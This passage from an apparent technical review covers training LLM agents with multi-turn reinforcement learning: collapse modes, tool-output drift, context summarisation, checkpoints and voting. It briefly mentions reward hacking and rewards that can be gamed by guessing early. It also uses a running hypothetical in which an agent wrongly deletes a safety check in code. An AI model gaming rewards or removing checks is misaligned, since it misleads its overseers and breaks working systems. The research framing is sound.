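The share of incomplete conversations should be chosen carefully, because the model may settle on always abstaining before it learns to tell complete problems from incomplete ones. If half are incomplete and the model can't yet tell them apart, always abstaining earns an average reward of 0.5, and always answering earns less unless its answers to complete problems are perfect. Once it can tell them apart, it should answer every complete problem, even a hard one, since a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 on average and abstaining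 earns zero.

Training starts with complete problems in one message, and the program records the average reward, $\bar r_0$. It then introduces conversations that give the problem in two pieces, and adds another piece each time the recent average reward reaches $\rho\bar r_0$, where $\rho$ is a fraction chosen in advance. If $\bar r_0$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.9, the model moves from two pieces to three when its average reaches 0.72. If the threshold were $\bar r_0$ itself, the model might never advance, because multi-turn conversations are harder than single messages.

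Li, Chen and colleagues report that the result on the gradual-instruction benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of correct abstention from 33.5% to 73.4%. These gains show that training can reduce the habit of answering too early, but because the rewards were automatic, they don't show that human raters had caused it. The reward depends only on the last message, so a model that guesses in the first four turns and abstains in the fifth still earns the full point. Ending conversations at different points discourages this over many attempts, but not within any one of them. An agent could also find the missing detail itself by opening a file or running a test, which this reward doesn't take into account.

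## Keeping multi-turn reinforcement learning from collapsing

A well-designed reward does little good if training fails before the agent has learned from it. In a typical collapse, the agent improves for a while, then gets abruptly worse and doesn't recover. Most experiments on this problem use rewards from automatic checks or simulated environments rather than from people, so they concern multi-turn reinforcement learning in general. They are relevant to RLHF because RLHF on whole conversations can use the same algorithms, but they can't show that human preferences cause a collapse.

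An agent deployed from a collapsed training run may repeat stock phrases or write broken tool calls. Developers can often tell what went wrong from the training logs, and the remedy depends on the type of failure.

### Repetitive reasoning

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models with PPO and GRPO on four tasks: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Frozen Lake (crossing slippery ice), Bandit (choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs) and WebShop (the shopping simulator). The agents improved at first and then collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban, but they kept improving on WebShop, where the model was already fairly good before training.

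Early in training, the agents reasoned about Bandit in varied ways, but later they repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this an "echo trap". If a phrase happens to come before a reward, training makes the agent more likely to use it. The phrase then appears in more of the traces used for the next update, and the alternatives disappear. Preference training produces a similar narrowing, although the rewards here came from the environment. Bandit attempts have only one turn, so long traces can't be the whole cause.

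The first warning of collapse is a narrower spread of rewards across repeated attempts at the same task. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread fell sharply at step 40 of training, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Bandit, the spread was lowest around step 70, but the reward didn't peak until step 120. In Sokoban, there was no warning because the spread and the reward fell together near step 10. A later sign is a spike in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of traces pushes on the model's weights. The spikes came at step 170 in Bandit, 110 in Sokoban and 90 in Frozen Lake, and recovery was unlikely after that.

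A narrow spread in reward can also mean that the agent is succeeding. If an agent passes a task with probability $q$, the standard deviation of its reward is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.22 whether it passes 95% or 5% of the time. The Frozen Lake agent was close to its best performance when the spread fell. A developer therefore needs to check the average reward and read some traces before concluding that a run is collapsing.

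The remedy, StarPO-S, trains at each step only on the tasks whose rewards vary most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. This filtering helped GRPO less. StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and lets probabilities rise further in one update than they can fall. Removing the penalty is riskier in RLHF, where the penalty also limits reward hacking.

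The default setting keeps only a quarter of the tasks, so with 8 tasks and 16 attempts at each, 96 of the 128 generated attempts go unused. Fresh traces are expensive to generate, but the agents learned faster when Wang and colleagues collected new ones after every update instead of reusing each batch for five or ten updates.

The filter doesn't ensure that the agent's reasoning is useful. Over 200 steps on Sokoban, the average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90. An agent trained without written reasoning did about as well (20.7% against 21.5%), and it did better on a version of the puzzle with new symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). The reward depended mainly on solving the puzzle, so a lucky guess after muddled reasoning earned as much as a sound plan.

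### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Developers often log entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, to catch this kind of repetition. But *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that entropy can miss, called "template collapse", in which the agent's reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the task.

Let $X$ be everything the agent has read and $Z$ the reasoning it writes next. The conditional entropy

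$$H(Z\mid X)=-\sum_x p(x)\sum_z p(z\mid x)\log_2 p(z\mid x)$$

is the average uncertainty about the reasoning when the input is known. Mutual information, $I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X)$, is the amount by which knowing the input reduces that uncertainty. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are to fix crashes and half are to speed up slow programs. A healthy agent starts a crash task with "find the failing input" or "read the error message", each half the time. It starts a speed task with either "time each function" or "look for repeated work". A collapsed agent starts every task, of either kind, with "let me think carefully" or "I'll go step by step".

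| Agent | Total entropy $H(Z)$ | Conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ | Mutual information $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Collapsed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both agents choose between two openings for any given task, so their logged conditional entropy looks the same, even though only the healthy agent's opening depends on the task.

Mutual information is impossible to calculate exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a piece of the agent's reasoning and calculate the probability the model assigns to it after each prompt in the batch. The original prompt should usually give the highest probability if the reasoning depends on the task, but otherwise it will do so only by chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. The test needs no second model, but 8 prompts with 16 attempts each require 1,024 scores.

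In their runs, this measure fell well before task performance did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The test is therefore a useful warning, but far from complete. An agent could pass it by copying a file name from the prompt into otherwise empty reasoning.

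Wang and colleagues also treat shorter reasoning as a sign of template collapse, but this is less convincing because reasoning got shorter in all eight settings they plotted, including a Sokoban run that already used their remedy.

Their explanation starts from the spread of rewards. With the advantage defined as each attempt's reward minus the group's average, the part of the gradient that comes from the task satisfies

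$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid X)}$$

where $C$ depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. If all 16 attempts at a task get the same reward, this part is zero. The only remaining forces are the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied output. Wang and colleagues argue that these push the reasoning on every task in the same way and so gradually erase the differences between tasks.

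The first half of this explanation is well supported. Tasks were sorted into four groups by the spread of their rewards, and a separate model was trained on each group. Task performance and mutual information both declined steadily from the group with the widest spread to the one with the narrowest.

It is less clear that the KL penalty causes the damage. The penalty compares the trained model with the reference model on the same input, and the reference model's reasoning presumably depends on that input, so the penalty should help preserve the dependence. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, because it rewards variety whether or not it relates to the input. Changing the strength of either term affected entropy more than mutual information, which also fits poorly with the explanation. A direct test would be to train on the low-spread tasks with both terms switched off.

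The inequality also doesn't apply to GRPO in this form, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Credits therefore have the same typical size in a group with one success in 16 attempts as in a group with eight.

The remedy ranks tasks by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts at each of eight tasks and succeeds 8, 8, 4, 1, 0, 0, 16 and 16 times. The variances are 0.25, 0.25, 0.19, 0.06 and zero for the rest. The first three make up 92% of the total, so training uses only those and discards the task that the agent solved once, although one success on a hard task may be the most useful trace in the batch.

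Filtering raised the best score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. It barely changed the results on two mathematics tasks, where the model already scored above 90%. Average scores rose by 0.8 to 6.9 points for all nine combinations of text model and algorithm, but 8 of the 36 individual results got worse.

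Part of the gain from filtering may only compensate for training on too few tasks at once. On Sokoban, with 128 attempts per update spread across 8 tasks, filtering raised the score from 15.6% to 23.6%. Unfiltered training on 128 tasks, with one attempt at each, also reached 23.6%. The best result, 27.4%, came from filtering with 32 tasks and four attempts at each. Filtering also cut the time per update by 26–41%, because fewer attempts went into the gradient calculation.

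The method assumes that differences in reward reflect differences in what the agent did. In Frozen Lake, its advantage disappeared when at least 80% of moves had random results. A coding agent with unreliable tests would have the same problem, since the filter would favor tasks where the tests pass or fail by luck. RLHF might have it too, because a learned reward model can give slightly different scores to equally good traces.

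### Drift after tool output

Tool results can destabilise training even when the agent's reasoning still depends on the task. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Training went smoothly when the model could write only one response, but when it could read the interpreter's output and continue for several turns, the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

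They trace the problem to interpreter output that differs from the model's pretraining text. Training already excluded this output from the loss, but it remained in the model's input. In one trace, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, but improbable stretches appeared in the second and third, and by the fourth the model was writing nonsense. Each improbable token became part of the input to the next turn, much as an agent's mistakes do in self-conditioning.

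Improbable tokens produce large gradients. A language model calculates a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model samples token $c$, the gradient of $\ln P(c)$ with respect to the logits is $1-P(c)$ for $c$ and $-P(j)$ for every other token $j$. The length of that vector is

$$\sqrt{(1-P(c))^2+\sum_{j\ne c}P(j)^2}=\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

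where the last sum covers all tokens, including $c$. If the sampled token had a probability of 0.9 and many others shared the rest, the result is about $\sqrt{1-1.8+0.81}=0.1$. If it had a probability of 0.001 and a rival had 0.95, the result is about $\sqrt{1-0.002+0.9025}=1.38$. The improbable token pushes on the logits almost 14 times as hard.

This term never exceeds $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), so it can't make the gradient explode on its own. The full gradient also multiplies it by the size of the advantage and by the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. PPO and GRPO cap the effect of a high ratio when the attempt did better than average, but not when it did worse. If other updates raise the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10. In a failed attempt, such a token then contributes a gradient more than 100 times as large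 as an ordinary token's.

Xue and colleagues argue that blaming sound early turns for late failures also teaches the model to avoid further turns and answer in one.

Their remedy is to look for "void turns", which contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. A void turn may consist of half a program, repeated text or a response that stops too soon. Training ignores every trace that contains one, including its good turns. The team also tested simpler remedies and report the best score that each unstable version reached within 1,000 updates:

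| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Ignore the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but train on the trace | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Ignore traces with void turns (SimpleTIR) | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Xue and colleagues emphasise the rise from 22.1 for a text-only baseline to 50.5 on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. That comparison combines the benefits of a Python interpreter and stable training. The gap between 20.8 and 50.5 better isolates the filter's effect, and noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

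ZeroTIR, which also trains a base model of the same size with tools, stabilised training by means other than filtering and reached 39.6. Among 32-billion-parameter models, ReTool, which begins with SFT, scored 67.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 59.9 for SimpleTIR. ReTool also started from a model already specialised in mathematics, so the SFT stage may not account for the whole difference.

Ignoring whole traces loses more training data as tasks get longer. If each turn has a 2% chance of being void, the filter discards about 10% of 5-turn traces but 59% of 44-turn traces. SimpleTIR allowed at most ten turns, and its AIME score didn't clearly improve as the limit rose. The definition of a void turn also has to change with the task, since a turn in which a coding agent only explains its plan may be useful. The filter would miss the deletion of the invoicing check, as would a penalty for invalid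 tool calls.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a similar account and explains why logged averages can look normal. It compares the trained model's probability for each token with the reference model's. During training, the most extreme differences grew for tokens that followed tool output, while average loss, reward and entropy remained stable.

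Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, 100 of which come after tool output. Ten of those 100 have become 20 times as probable as under the reference model, and the other tokens have hardly changed. In Microsoft's analysis, the noise in the gradient is proportional to the average square of this probability ratio. The ten tokens contribute $10\times20^2=4{,}000$ to the sum of squares and the other 990 contribute about 990, so 1% of the tokens produce about 80% of the total. The 95th percentile of the ratio is about 1 over the whole batch, but 20 among the tokens after tool output.

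The remedy is to log extreme ratios separately for the text after tool results. Limiting what the tools could return also suppressed the growth, but it may remove information an agent needs. Microsoft describes its experiments as small and diagnostic, so they are better evidence for logging these ratios separately than for how often the problem occurs.

### Corrupted tool calls

Training can also damage an agent's ability to call tools. Models use special control tokens to mark the start and end of a tool call and the end of a turn, and the harness needs these tokens to run the call. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make some of these tokens far too likely.

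They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 multi-turn questions from the function-calling benchmark BFCL-V3. An automatic check gave a reward of 1 if the final state and the calls were both right, and 0 otherwise. With GRPO alone, the Qwen2.5 model's reward suddenly dropped to almost zero and its KL divergence from the reference model jumped.

The outputs had begun to deteriorate before that. At first the model kept tool calls and ordinary text separate, but then stray markers appeared in its text. By the end it often wrote only the marker that opens a tool call, immediately followed by the marker that ends the turn. Counting malformed calls would therefore have given some warning.

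The most successful remedy alternates reinforcement learning with SFT. After a round of reinforcement learning, the program collects the questions on which every attempt failed and trains the model to imitate their correct solutions. It then starts a longer round of reinforcement learning. A second version also trains the model on written analyses of its attempts by GPT-5 mini. Hao and colleagues tested the finished Qwen2.5 models on BFCL-V3 and on ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools. They ran ACEBench once with the call format from training and once with a new format:

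| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | BFCL-V3 | New tools, same format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Alternating GRPO and SFT | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, with written analyses | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

The GRPO row is the best evidence that the model had not lost its underlying ability. The model failed every question in the familiar format but did nearly as well as the untrained model in the new one. This evidence covers only simple tool use, because every version, including the untrained model, scored zero on the multi-turn questions in the new format.

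SFT has the opposite effect, keeping the familiar format intact but making the model depend on it. Alternating the two methods reduced this dependence but didn't remove it, and all the trained models did worse than the untrained one on unfamiliar tools in either format. A developer whose harness always uses one format may accept these drawbacks, but they would outweigh the benefits for an agent that has to work with many harnesses.

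Alternation seems to matter, because mixing the correct answers directly into reinforcement learning didn't work. When the team replaced one of every eight attempts with a correct solution, the Qwen2.5 model scored 1.5%. When they gave it hints during some attempts and removed them before the update, it scored 0%. In both cases, training used text that the model was unlikely to write from the prompt alone, and KL divergence rose much more than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

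These scores are from the final models, so a developer who stopped training before the collapse would have got better results from some of the failed methods. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, compared with 0.05 in Roitman's example of a chat model. The two settings aren't directly comparable, but a stronger penalty would be an easy alternative to test.

For Qwen3, SFT alone scored 20.0% and alternation 23.3%, but SFT followed by GRPO collapsed to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the empty reasoning section they inserted before each action during reinforcement learning to turn off the model's thinking. The SFT examples had no such section, so the format was unfamiliar to the model when reinforcement learning began. The researchers also removed the section before calculating the updates, so the model was trained on its actions in a different context from the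 one in which it generated them.

### Training on a different context

The same mismatch can arise whenever a harness shortens the agent's history. Suppose it summarises the early turns of the invoicing task and leaves out the reason for the check. The agent then has a 0.5 probability of starting to delete the check, compared with 0.05 if it had read the full history. If the training program uses the full history, it calculates a ratio of $0.05/0.5=0.1$ before the model has changed.

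The attempt fails, so training should make the deletion less likely. But at a ratio of 0.1, PPO's limit on update size applies as if the deletion's probability had already fallen far enough, so the deletion gets no update. The agent keeps deleting the check whenever it reads the summary.

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch in Qwen3-8B during training on mathematics and web search. If the contexts matched, the typical ratio between a token's probability in training and in generation would be close to 1. With GRPO, the ratio rose from 0.89 to 0.97 after 30 steps on mathematics, but only from about 0.80 to 0.83 after 14 steps on search tasks.

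Their method, reverse-turn policy optimisation (RTPO), stores the exact context that the model read at each turn and uses it again in training. It also changes how the agent learns from an attempt:

1. The agent completes the task, and the program saves the state of the environment before every turn.
2. The program returns to the last turn, and the agent takes that turn twice more from the same state.
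3. Training compares the two results and updates the model on the tokens of that turn only.
4. The program moves back one turn and repeats the process, with the updated model finishing the task each time.

This gives each turn its own credit, as REFUEL does in conversations. It also avoids a delay that affects long attempts when many run in parallel. By the time a long attempt ends, training on shorter ones may have changed the model, so its trace no longer represents the current policy.

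Across eight benchmarks, the model averaged 37.0% before training, 53.7% with GRPO and 61.7% with RTPO. The study's abstract gives the improvement over GRPO as 21.5%, but that figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model. RTPO's average was 8.0 points higher than GRPO's, a relative gain of 15%.

The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the contexts. The agent trained with RTPO also made about 2,250 tool calls in the tests, compared with 660 for the GRPO agent, and most of the extra calls were web searches. It may have done better on search questions partly because it searched more.

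A second experiment removed the mismatch by giving every method the full history. With RTPO's credit assignment, the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, only one point above the best competing method. SeeUPO, an earlier turn-by-turn method, scored 73% on AIME 2024 with the smaller model and the full history, compared with 20% with the larger model in the main experiment. Other settings may have differed too, but the size of this gap suggests that keeping the whole history, when it fits in the context window, may help more than a better algorithm.

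Like REFUEL, RTPO needs an environment that can return to an earlier turn. Training on the stored contexts also takes more computation, because the model rereads overlapping text for every turn. With 44 turns of 1,000 tokens each and a context limit of 8,000 tokens, it would process about 324,000 tokens instead of 44,000. The experiments allowed only three turns for mathematics and six for search, so they don't show whether the method is practical for tasks that long.

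Before training starts, a developer can test for the mismatch by having the training program score a few traces without changing the model's weights. The new probabilities should match those recorded during generation. Small differences are normal because the training and generation programs may round numbers differently, but a typical ratio of 0.89 between the probabilities means that the model would be trained on a context it wasn't given during generation.

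## Limiting the damage while the agent runs

Even a well-trained agent will make some mistakes over a long task. The harness can limit the damage by controlling what the model reads, checking its work and undoing bad steps. These remedies don't change the model's weights, and they can help whether or not RLHF caused the loss of coherence. Some work better if the model has also trained with them.

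### Removing or keeping the history

If a model makes more mistakes when its input contains earlier ones, one remedy is to include less of its history. Sinha and colleagues tried this on the running-sum task with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the model's input. The smaller the window, the longer Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate.

The running sum suits this treatment because it requires only the latest total, while most agent tasks also require earlier information. With a window of 20 turns, the invoicing agent at step 40 could read back only to step 20, so it would not see the failing test at step 3 or the fix at step 12.

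Sinha and colleagues also tried keeping the history and telling the model to verify its previous total before each new addition, recalculating the whole sum if necessary. When the Gemma 3 models also reasoned step by step, this helped them in early turns. But the extra text filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Chen and colleagues cite similar evidence that self-correction on reasoning tasks is unreliable without outside information such as a test result.

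Other evidence favors keeping more of the history. Cai, Fang and colleagues (*AutoForge*, 2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model on simulated customer service, with an automatic check of the final database as the reward. Qwen3 normally discards its earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. The team kept all of it, both in training and in use, and reported a significant improvement. Because they didn't test the two changes separately, the result doesn't show whether keeping old reasoning would help a model trained without it.

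The two findings are compatible. A customer-service agent's earlier reasoning often contains its analysis of the request and its plan, which it can't recover from the latest tool result. In the running-sum task, old turns contain nothing useful and may contain errors. Most agent histories contain both useful reasoning and material that is useless or wrong, so it probably makes sense to keep decisions and the reasons for them while removing the details of failed attempts. Neither study tested this, but an experimenter could run one agent on the same tasks with its full history, then without its old reasoning, then without the details of its failed attempts.

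### Summarising and folding

A summary keeps some of the old information in much less space. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, use a typical procedure for coding agents:

1. The harness tracks how much of the context limit remains.
2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, it asks the model to summarise the goal, completed actions, important results, unresolved errors and likely next steps.
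3. It starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and the latest two turns in full.
4. The agent continues from there, with at most three summaries per task.

The agent can no longer read anything the summary leaves out. To measure how much the summary's quality matters, Li, Hou and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. The best summariser may have preserved more detail, but it may also have suggested better next steps, since the summary instructions ask for them.

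A fixed format can make some omissions less likely. *ACM* (2026) describes two examples. ACON fills in preset slots, and AgentFold records what the agent explored, what it concluded and what remains open. The invoicing agent would need a slot for decisions and their reasons, because "crash fixed" would leave out why the extra line has to stay.

Summaries triggered by a full context can also interrupt the agent in the middle of a subtask. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose when to shorten its history. The agent calls a "branch" tool with instructions for a subtask and works on it in a temporary extension of its context. When it finishes, it calls a "return" tool with a short report. The harness then removes the steps inside the branch and keeps the report.

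The invoicing agent could fix the crash in one branch, return "added a check for empty orders; the test fails without it", and then look for slow code in a second branch. Any failed attempts at the first fix would no longer be in its context, which might also reduce self-conditioning, although the study didn't measure that.

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with each kind of history. The rewards came from unit tests for software tasks and from a language model that judged the answers to research questions, not from human preferences. After training, the agents solved these shares of 150 research questions and 500 software tasks:

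| History and training | Context limit | Research questions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, GRPO | 32K tokens | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history, GRPO | 327K tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, GRPO | 32K, with up to 10 summaries | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, GRPO | 32K, with up to 10 branches | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, GRPO with added penalties | 32K, with up to 10 branches | 62.0% | 58.0% |

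With folding, the agent matched the results of keeping a full history while using a tenth of the active context. It is less certain that folding is better than summarising, because with ordinary GRPO the folding agent solved only six more research questions and seven more software tasks than the summarising agent. The larger lead in the last row depends on penalties that the summarising agent didn't get.

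Those penalties discourage the agent from working for long outside a branch, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls. The program subtracts them from the final reward but keeps the result from falling below 0. If half the attempts in a group succeed, a token with no penalty in a successful attempt gets a credit of +1. The 0.2 penalty for straying from the subtask lowers a token's credit to +0.6, and a token in a failed tool call gets −1. Every token in a failed attempt already gets −1, so the penalties only affect what the agent learns from successful attempts.

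Ordinary GRPO reduced the share of software attempts that finished within the context limit from 78% to 61%, while GRPO with the penalties raised it to 96%. The trained agent also coped with longer tasks than it had seen in training. Given 50 questions in one session, it used an average of 32.6 branches, although its training tasks had allowed at most ten.

### Training on summaries

A model trained only on full histories may handle summaries badly. Li, Hou and colleagues tested this by training two models with PPO, using task correctness as the reward. One version trained without summaries. Another trained with them, but the updates excluded the summary text, so the model learned to use summaries without learning to write them. In the full method, the final reward also trained the summaries. Each cell gives the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, then on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line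 tasks:

| Training | Summaries in use? | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | No | 47.3% / 14.6% | 57.8% / 18.0% |
| No reinforcement learning | Yes | 50.5% / 13.5% | 59.8% / 21.3% |
| Without summaries | No | 52.5% / 16.9% | 58.3% / 20.2% |
| Without summaries | Yes | 48.2% / 12.4% | 62.5% / 23.6% |
| With summaries, but not trained to write them | Yes | 54.5% / 12.4% | 64.5% / 21.7% |
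| With summaries, and trained to write them | Yes | 56.0% / 20.2% | 66.4% / 26.2% |

Adding summaries to models trained without them lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's scores by more than four points on both benchmarks but raised GLM-4.5-Air's. A mismatch between training and use therefore sometimes lowers performance.

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from learning to work from summaries. Training the models to write the summaries added less than two points there, or three to four tasks out of 200, but accounted for nearly all the improvement on Terminal-Bench. The summaries grew longer and more detailed with this training and shorter without it, which suggests that the untrained summaries left out useful details.

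For GLM-4.7-Flash on SWE-bench, replacing the summariser with Qwen3.5-27B worked almost as well as the whole training method (55.5% against 56.0%). A developer who can't retrain the agent could try replacing the summariser first.

Training on summaries also complicates credit assignment, because each summary splits the trace into segments. If every segment counts equally, a token in a 500-token summary has 100 times the influence of a token in a 50,000-token stretch of work. Li, Hou and colleagues weighted all tokens equally instead. GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% on SWE-bench with this change and 60.0% without it, which is about what it scored before training. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses another source of instability: a change in how the model writes summaries also changes what it reads later. It calculates separate losses for summaries and actions, and adds a term that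 discourages the model from acting differently on a shortened context than on the full one.

The final reward is weak evidence about any one summary, so some methods score summaries directly. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes CoMem, which trains a separate model to write summaries for a fixed agent. A summary scores well if the agent takes the same next action after reading it as after reading the full history. This gives quick feedback, but a summary written at step 20 of the invoicing task could get full marks without mentioning the check, because the agent doesn't need that information until step 40. This scoring also rewards summaries that lead the agent to make the same mistakes it makes with the full history.

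### Checks after each step

A better history can't undo a mistake that has already changed the files. The harness also needs a way to detect and repair it. If an agent gets a step right with probability $p$, and a check catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the new accuracy is

$$p' = 1-(1-p)(1-c).$$

With $p=0.99$ and $c=0.9$, accuracy rises to 99.9%, and the horizon formula gives a 50% horizon of 693 steps instead of 69. This assumes that errors are independent and reversible, and that the check never makes a correct step wrong. If it also spoils 0.5% of correct steps, the 50% horizon is 117 steps.

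The gain also shrinks if the checker shares the agent's blind spots. A second copy of the model might look at the invoicing file at step 40 and agree that the extra line is clutter. Suppose the checker always misses a certain share of the agent's errors for this reason and catches 90% of the rest:

| Errors the checker always misses | Accuracy after the check | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 693 steps |
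| 10% | 99.81% | 365 steps |
| 25% | 99.675% | 213 steps |
| 50% | 99.45% | 126 steps |
| All | 99.00% | 69 steps |

More checks of the same kind can't remove this limit. If the checkers all miss the same quarter of errors, the horizon can at most quadruple, from 69 steps to 277. An agent checking its own work may do much worse. If it repaired only one error in seven, close to the rate at which Rahman and colleagues' agents caught mistakes when nothing had visibly failed, the horizon would rise to 81 steps. The unit test for empty orders is a better check than another reading by the same model, because its result doesn't depend on the model's bias toward tidy code.

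### Checkpoints and restarts

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's working state, such as its files and running programs. It makes many errors reversible even if nobody knows how to repair them. In the invoicing task, the harness could save the files before each edit and, after it, rerun every test that had passed so far. After step 40 the test for empty orders would fail, and the harness would restore the files from before the deletion. The agent would keep its work from steps 13 to 39.

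Checkpoints also make restarts much cheaper. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time and a perfect test shows whether the work is right. If the test runs only at the end, the agent has to start again after every failure. For a task of $n$ steps, it will take $n/0.99^n$ steps on average. If the harness tests and saves after every ten steps, the agent only has to repeat the last ten:

| Length of task | Average steps, restarting from the beginning | Average steps, restarting from the last checkpoint |
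|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 273 | 111 |
| 500 steps | about 76,000 | 553 |

Real tests miss some errors. If the test misses a tenth of the faulty ten-step segments, the finished 500-step task will be correct 59% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a single attempt without tests.

A saved copy is useful only if the harness can identify it as worth restoring. In the five traces where agents destroyed a correct patch, the agents couldn't see the benchmark's tests, so even with a saved copy, the harness would have had to choose it over later versions without using those tests. The harness could compare all the saved versions on the project's own tests, but this works only if those tests cover the bug.

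The harness designer also has to choose how much of a failed attempt the agent sees after a restart. If the attempt stays in the history, the agent may copy its mistakes, and the history will describe files that no longer exist. If the harness removes all record of the attempt, an agent whose outputs vary little may repeat it. A short note such as "removing this check made the empty-order test fail" avoids both problems.

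The harness has to check irreversible actions, such as sending an email, before they happen, for example by asking a person to approve them.

### Very small steps and voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes these ideas to an extreme by giving the model one tiny step at a time with almost no history. It tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

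Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the calls for the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one possible wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that puts the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that puts the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. Therefore

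$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is this probability raised to the power of 1,048,575:

| Lead required | Success if each vote is 99% accurate | Success if each vote is 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes little more than three votes per move on average, because the model usually gets easy moves right every time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment, the program completed the whole puzzle without an error.

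Voting usually fails on any step where the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. If each vote is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and under 2% when it needs a lead of ten. Meyerson and colleagues first looked for such steps by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and found none that it got wrong both times. But a sample of that size could easily miss a problem that affects 300 moves in the full puzzle.

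In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The program reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them left more moves with two wrong votes.

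Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped in the running-sum task. At each turn they sampled several answers from Gemma 3 12B without written reasoning, using about as many tokens in total as one reasoned answer, and kept the most common answer. Voting was only slightly better than a single answer when the model got one number per turn, and it was still worse than letting the model reason when it got two.

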